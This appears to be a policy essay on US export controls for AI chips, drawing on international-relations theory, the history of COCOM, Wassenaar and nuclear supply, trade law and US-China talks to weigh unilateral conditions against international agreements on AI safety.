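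Fishman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that a chokepoint also requires a near monopoly. Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85%. By comparison, nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions involve the dollar. Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia is lower, partly because it includes chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Those companies are also American, so the difference matters little for US export controls.

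Farrell and Newman expected other states to try to escape their dependence on hubs that another state controls. Before the First World War, Germany tried to develop wireless communication in response to Britain's control of undersea cables. In 2018 the American ban on ZTE apparently led China to reconsider its dependence on foreign chipmakers. But they think the United States has more to fear from its European allies, who control important hubs themselves or could credibly build new ones. This helps to explain why Washington negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, which have that kind of power in the chip industry, but announced terms to Malaysia and Brazil, which do not.

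### Making refusal more expensive

A country can join an arrangement willingly and still be worse off than before it existed. Gruber (1999), in *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power*, gives the example of the European Monetary System, which limited movements between its members' currencies. Italy and Britain would have preferred to keep their floating exchange rates. But France and Germany could create the system without them, so Italy and Britain joined to avoid being left behind. In a later book, *Ruling the World*, Gruber calls this ability to proceed without others "go-it-alone power".

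Some invented numbers show how it could work for chips:

| Outcome | Value to the United States | Value to Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on free sale, as before | 5 | 10 |
| Conditions on chips, and Malaysia accepts | 8 | 6 |
| Conditions on chips, and Malaysia refuses | 6 | 2 |

Malaysia accepts because 6 is better than 2, but it gets 4 less than it would under free sale. The United States can force this choice because it would gain even if Malaysia refused, getting 6 instead of 5. If a refusal left the United States with only 4, perhaps because Nvidia lost too many sales, Malaysia could hold out in the hope that Washington would drop the conditions. Malaysia could also refuse if Huawei offered it chips worth more than 6.

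A government's signature is therefore weak evidence that it likes the terms. The UAE's license-free access since July 2026 is clearly better than the licensing that began in 2023, but it is narrower than the access Emirati buyers had before that, when they generally needed no license, and it came with enormous investment promises.

In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credits Gruber's book with new insights into why states join international institutions, but disagrees with its explanation of why those institutions have become stronger and more numerous. Gruber's theory is also hard to test, since it depends on what a government would have chosen if it still had an option it has lost. The test is easier than usual for chips, because buyers in Malaysia had free access until recently and nobody there asked for a license requirement.

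### When great powers disagree

Daniel Drezner starts from the size of markets instead of the control of hubs. In *All Politics Is Global*, he argues that global rules are effective if the great powers agree on them, and fragmented or ineffective if they do not. In a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, he counted only the United States and the EU as great powers in this sense, because they regulated the largest markets.

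Whether governments agree on rules depends largely on how hard it would be for each to change its existing ones. Change is hardest in mature industries whose owners and workers cannot easily move to something else. American and European rules on genetically modified crops differed from the start, and farmers, biotechnology companies and consumer groups had too much at stake for either government to give way. Other countries split between the two sets. The United States and the EU both wanted stricter financial standards, so they worked through small clubs that left out the developing countries most likely to object.

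The United States and China disagree over chips, and third countries are in a worse position than they were with crops. A government could choose between the American and European rules on genetically modified maize, but it has no such choice with American and Chinese export rules because both can apply to the same factory.

Drezner measures power by market size, which fits the chip controls less well. A government with a large market can threaten to keep foreign goods out, whereas BIS threatens to withhold American ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the EU's share of AI compute at about 5%. The EU can't ration chips, but developers who want European customers have to follow its AI Act. With the November 2026 rule, Washington also threatened to use its market power by restricting imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

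The theory also gives some reason to hope for agreements on AI safety, because frontier AI is a young industry. If rules become harder to change as an industry matures, governments will find it easier to agree on tests and incident reports now than after companies have spent another decade adapting to different national laws.

### COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Drezner wrote for Cato Unbound that powerful states can also switch forums when one does not suit them, or use "unilateral, extraterritorial measures". American export policy since the Cold War has followed that pattern.

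From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. Members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and each could veto another's request to sell a listed item. They negotiated these controls, but most members depended on American money or protection, and a 1951 law let Washington cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the bloc.

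COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia. Members make their own licensing decisions and cannot veto each other's sales, as they could under COCOM, but adding an item to the shared list requires consensus, so Russia can block any proposal. *U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) explains that members usually get one chance a year to add an item, and that the process can take three years even in favorable conditions. The founding document says the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", so Washington could not have used it to target China even if Russia had left.

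Some governments have tried an informal method called "Wassenaar minus one", in which like-minded members adopt matching controls at home. This avoids Russia's veto, but each government must pass the controls under its own law, and those laws differ widely. According to Allen and Goldston, no American ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and the EU and its member states have no counterpart to the Entity List. Even a willing ally could not have copied the American chip rules quickly. These legal gaps are only part of the explanation, because most allies could have required licenses for some advanced chips if they had wanted to.

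### The understanding with the Netherlands and Japan

The October 2022 American controls on chipmaking equipment could not succeed alone, because China could buy from ASML and Japanese toolmakers instead. An American official told Reuters at the time that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an understanding, which they have not published. Japan then required licenses for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 law. The Netherlands issued its own regulation that June under an EU provision that lets member states control exports for public security. China's ambassador in The Hague had warned that Dutch alignment with Washington would "not be without consequences". By September, 11 months after the American controls, both countries' rules were in force.

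American pressure continued after the negotiations. The Dutch rules did not cover some older ASML machines, but in October 2023 BIS claimed authority over them because they contained American parts. In September 2024, the Netherlands put those machines under its own licensing, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington. This is close to what Gruber describes, because the Dutch government could no longer leave the machines uncontrolled and could decide only whether to replace American controls with its own.

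Even so, Dutch officials decide on the licenses under Dutch law and can be questioned in the Dutch parliament, an arrangement Malaysia has not been offered. Washington had a practical reason to accept this for machines but not for chips. Without Dutch cooperation, China could have bought equipment that no American company makes. BIS would lose little if the Dutch refused to join the chip rules, because no Dutch company sells an alternative to Nvidia's processors.

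### Control, diffusion and leverage

Americans also disagree about what they want from chip exports. In late 2024, shortly before the diffusion rule came out, Winter-Levy described three strategies in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper.

Supporters of **control** want to keep the best chips and models within a small group of allies. They expect AI to become decisive for economic and military power within a few years. They worry that a host government could steal models from a data center on its territory, or seize the building as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Some also argue that the more countries compete to build the most advanced AI, the less time each will take to test its systems for safety.

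Supporters of **diffusion** want to sell American AI widely before competitors arrive. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to spread through the economy and most benefited the countries that used it most widely. They think Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly deprived British companies of customers and helped other countries get ahead. American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign rivals in the same way.

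Under the **leverage** approach, Washington sells chips in return for concessions, but it is hard to judge how badly the buyer needs them. If American negotiators ask for too little, they give away a strategic technology for little in return, and if they ask for too much, they lose the sale and perhaps the partner. Separate quotas also invite countries to compare their treatment. One industry source called the quotas a "trustometer", a public measure of how far the United States trusts each country.

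Advocates of control and advocates of diffusion disagree mostly about how soon AI will bring great breakthroughs. If they are close, even a short lead may justify billions in lost sales, but if AI changes the world slowly, the lead is worth little and the lost customers may not come back.

Each strategy leads to a different sort of agreement. Control requires an agreement only among close allies, such as the coalition of democracies that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed with Tawil in 2026. Under diffusion, Washington has less to bargain with after each sale. Leverage produces the most agreements, but they become general rules only if negotiators ask every buyer for similar things. The modified tiers that the Carnegie Endowment favored in May 2025 mixed the strategies, with better treatment for India, Israel and Poland and chip deals for "geopolitical swing states". The Trump administration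 has also mixed them, but it has asked the Gulf states mainly for money, security and loyalty, and for hardly any rules on AI.

### Chips in return for safety commitments

Some researchers would use the same leverage for AI safety. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) takes the idea from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States, which then led the world in nuclear technology, offered to share it for peaceful uses while trying to limit the danger. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries, and keep outsiders from undercutting the arrangement.

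Winter-Levy's paper for the Carnegie Endowment lists conditions that O'Keefe and RAND's Lennart Heim have supported or that would fit their approach. A country that wanted chips might have to:

- report AI incidents and protect the weights of frontier models
- set up a safety institute that works with those of other countries
- hold its companies to the commitments of the G7's Hiroshima Process, a set of voluntary principles for AI developers
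- require data centers to identify their customers, and keep a register of advanced chips.

Several of these conditions resemble what BIS already asks of operators, but O'Keefe wants them "narrowly tailored to prevent global catastrophic risks from frontier AI", which would leave out small purchases and unrelated diplomatic demands. By that standard, a chip agreement would not include an Emirati promise to pay for data centers in the United States.

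The nuclear precedent is encouraging in that one supplier's conditions became part of an international system. The United States at first required its own inspections of the reactors and fuel it supplied, under agreements with individual countries. During the 1960s the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took over many of those inspections, although the suppliers kept control over what they sold.

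Nuclear history gives less reason to trust promises of peaceful use. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. Such promises are even harder to verify for AI chips. A reactor has to be operated differently to produce material for weapons, and inspectors know what to look for. But a chip that runs a hospital's software can be switched to training a dangerous model within hours, without any change visible from outside.

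### From security conditions to safety rules

Suppose an Indian company builds a data center with 100,000 H100s, serves only Indian customers, and trains a model that could help someone design a pathogen. BIS's November 2026 rule requires no license for the chips and places no conditions on the model. Yet a French data center that rents 250 B300s to a Chinese furniture maker to do its accounts needs a license for new chips. This makes sense for a security rule aimed at China, but a rule aimed at dangerous AI would make restricting the Indian company a higher priority.

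| | Chip conditions today | A shared AI safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| What creates a duty | The buyer's location, ownership and customers | The scale of training and the abilities of the model |
| What companies must do | Check customers and obtain licenses | Test models, report incidents and maintain safeguards |
| Who has the duties | Mostly foreign companies and their suppliers | Developers in every member country, including the United States |
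| Who decides whether they comply | BIS | National regulators under common standards, or a joint body |
| How the rule changes | BIS publishes an amendment | The members negotiate one |

BIS could change its requirements for foreign companies on its own. Its governing statute has broad purposes, so it could probably require safety tests as a condition of a large license. Checking the test results would be harder, since a location signal shows only where a chip is. Inspectors would need access to training records and the model itself, which many companies guard more closely than their servers.

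Applying the same duties at home would be the bigger political step. Congress has not required American developers to test frontier models before release. If BIS required such tests in Malaysia, a Malaysian startup would face a rule that federal law does not impose on OpenAI. Other governments would reasonably call this a trade barrier.

The United States could make a modest start without a treaty or a new organization. BIS already gives an exemption to some lithography machines from countries with their own controls, and it could offer a similar one to data centers. If Malaysia required operators to identify large customers, secure their chips and report serious incidents, companies under Malaysian supervision would no longer need American licenses. Malaysia would then have a reason to write the law, and BIS would have one fewer country to supervise. The exemption could later require safety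 tests as well, once the United States had adopted them itself.

### Speed and legitimacy

Speed is the best argument for acting alone. BIS put its November rule into force on the day of publication, while a Wassenaar listing can take three years. Egan estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, which comes to about 22 over three years. A limit that took diplomats that long to settle could be useless before anyone applied it. Any agreement on compute would therefore need a way to revise its limits without renegotiating the whole text.

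But a rule written quickly may not work. The diffusion rule, for example, never really operated. The Dutch and Japanese controls took less than a year to arrange and have lasted, so a small group of governments that want the same thing can evidently move fast enough.

The United States loses legitimacy by acting alone. This matters in practice because BIS cannot inspect a warehouse in Johor without Malaysia's consent, and a government that helped write a rule has more reason to investigate those who break it. A French parliamentary report from 2016, which Farrell and Newman quote, said that Europeans put up with American pressure beyond U.S. borders because of "shared democratic values and indeed economic interests". It warned that American abuse of this power would upset the balance.

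In July 2025, CNAS (2025) advised Washington to build legitimacy by working through multilateral and standard-setting bodies, and to draw Brazil and India closer through partnerships tailored to each country. Sixteen months later, BIS announced a license requirement for Brazil, with no way for the country to avoid it.

Defenders of unilateral rules can answer that a forum open to everyone would include the governments the rules are meant to restrain. Drezner's research partly supports them, since he finds that weaker states can block decisions in universal organizations but that great powers then go elsewhere. This is a reason not to give every country a veto, but Washington could still publish what a country must do to join. Doing so would barely slow Washington down and would address much of the complaint.

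### Credibility after repeated reversals

A buyer who expects a rule to disappear has little reason to pay for complying with it. In the invented example above, Malaysia gets 6 if it accepts the conditions. Assume that it can't recover what it has spent on compliance, so it gets 6 even if Washington later drops them. If it waits, it gets 10 should Washington drop the conditions and 2 should it keep them. With p as the probability that Washington drops them:

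Value of waiting = 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

Waiting is better than accepting once p, the probability of another reversal, is above one half. After the withdrawal of the diffusion rule, the abandoned replacement of March 2026 and the approval of H200 sales to China, a foreign government could reasonably consider that probability quite high. It would then delay even if it would have accepted a lasting rule.

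Washington can also disappoint a government that complies, as Malaysia found when its own chip permits did not spare it the 2026 license requirement.

An agreement would help only if it were harder to leave than a regulation is to repeal. Some agreements are easy to leave. Farrell and Newman open their article with President Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement, which he carried out without a vote in Congress. A more formal agreement can fail too. In 1963 the United States promised India fuel for its nuclear plant at Tarapur for 30 years. In 1978 Congress set stricter conditions for nuclear exports, India would not accept them, and France took over the supply a few years later. A country that loses American AI chips has no other supplier of comparable size, so it has more reason than India had to ask for a firm promise.

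Washington could make its promises firmer by writing them into law or by committing to a fixed notice period before it changes the terms. Two years' notice would cover much of the useful life of a generation of chips. BIS would probably want an exception for emergencies, and the value of the promise would depend on how narrow that exception was.

### The security exception in trade law

The main treaty on trade in goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbids most restrictions on exports, including those imposed through licenses. It also requires each member to treat exports to all other members equally. Requiring a license for exports to Malaysia but not to France is hard to reconcile with either rule unless an exception applies.

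The relevant exception, Article XXI, lets a government take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations, including war, an "emergency in international relations", and trade that supplies a military. The United States reads "which it considers" to mean that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. World Trade Organization panels have disagreed. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measure was plausibly connected to it. In 2022, other panels rejected the American security defense of tariffs on steel and aluminum.

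By that standard, the United States would have a fair case for controlling chips that might serve China's military through a rented data center. It would have a weaker case for requiring a Thai bank with no Chinese customers to get a license, and a still weaker one for exempting the bank's American competitor. If BIS required safety tests, it would have to explain why a badly tested model threatened essential security. That argument is plausible for models that could help build weapons but not for most others.

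If the United States lost such a case, little would change in the short run. The organization's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. Washington can therefore leave a dispute unresolved by appealing the ruling, as it did after the steel cases. Trade law gives Malaysia grounds to object but no way to force a change. An agreement would settle the matter between the governments that signed it, although a country left out could still complain that it got worse terms.

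### The talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

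If Drezner is right, an agreement between the United States and China would matter more than any number of deals with chip buyers, because the two countries have most of the world's AI compute. So far they have agreed on very little that could become a requirement for data centers or developers. The public accounts do not mention chips in third countries, and BIS published its limits on Chinese customers in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting.

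The incident channel could still become useful to other countries. To run it, American and Chinese officials will need to agree roughly on which events are serious enough to report. Washington could then ask chip buyers to report the same events. Because China would have accepted the standard too, Malaysia could agree without appearing to take sides, which it cannot do when a license condition is aimed at Chinese customers.

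Talks between the United States and China also carry a risk for other countries. A government could rewrite its laws to satisfy American conditions, and Washington could later trade those conditions away in a negotiation that government was not invited to. Washington has already suspended its affiliates rule under the trade truce with Beijing. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Henry Farrell argues that the United States must adjust to a world in which other countries have chokepoints too, and recalls Secretary of State Rubio's complaint that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths.
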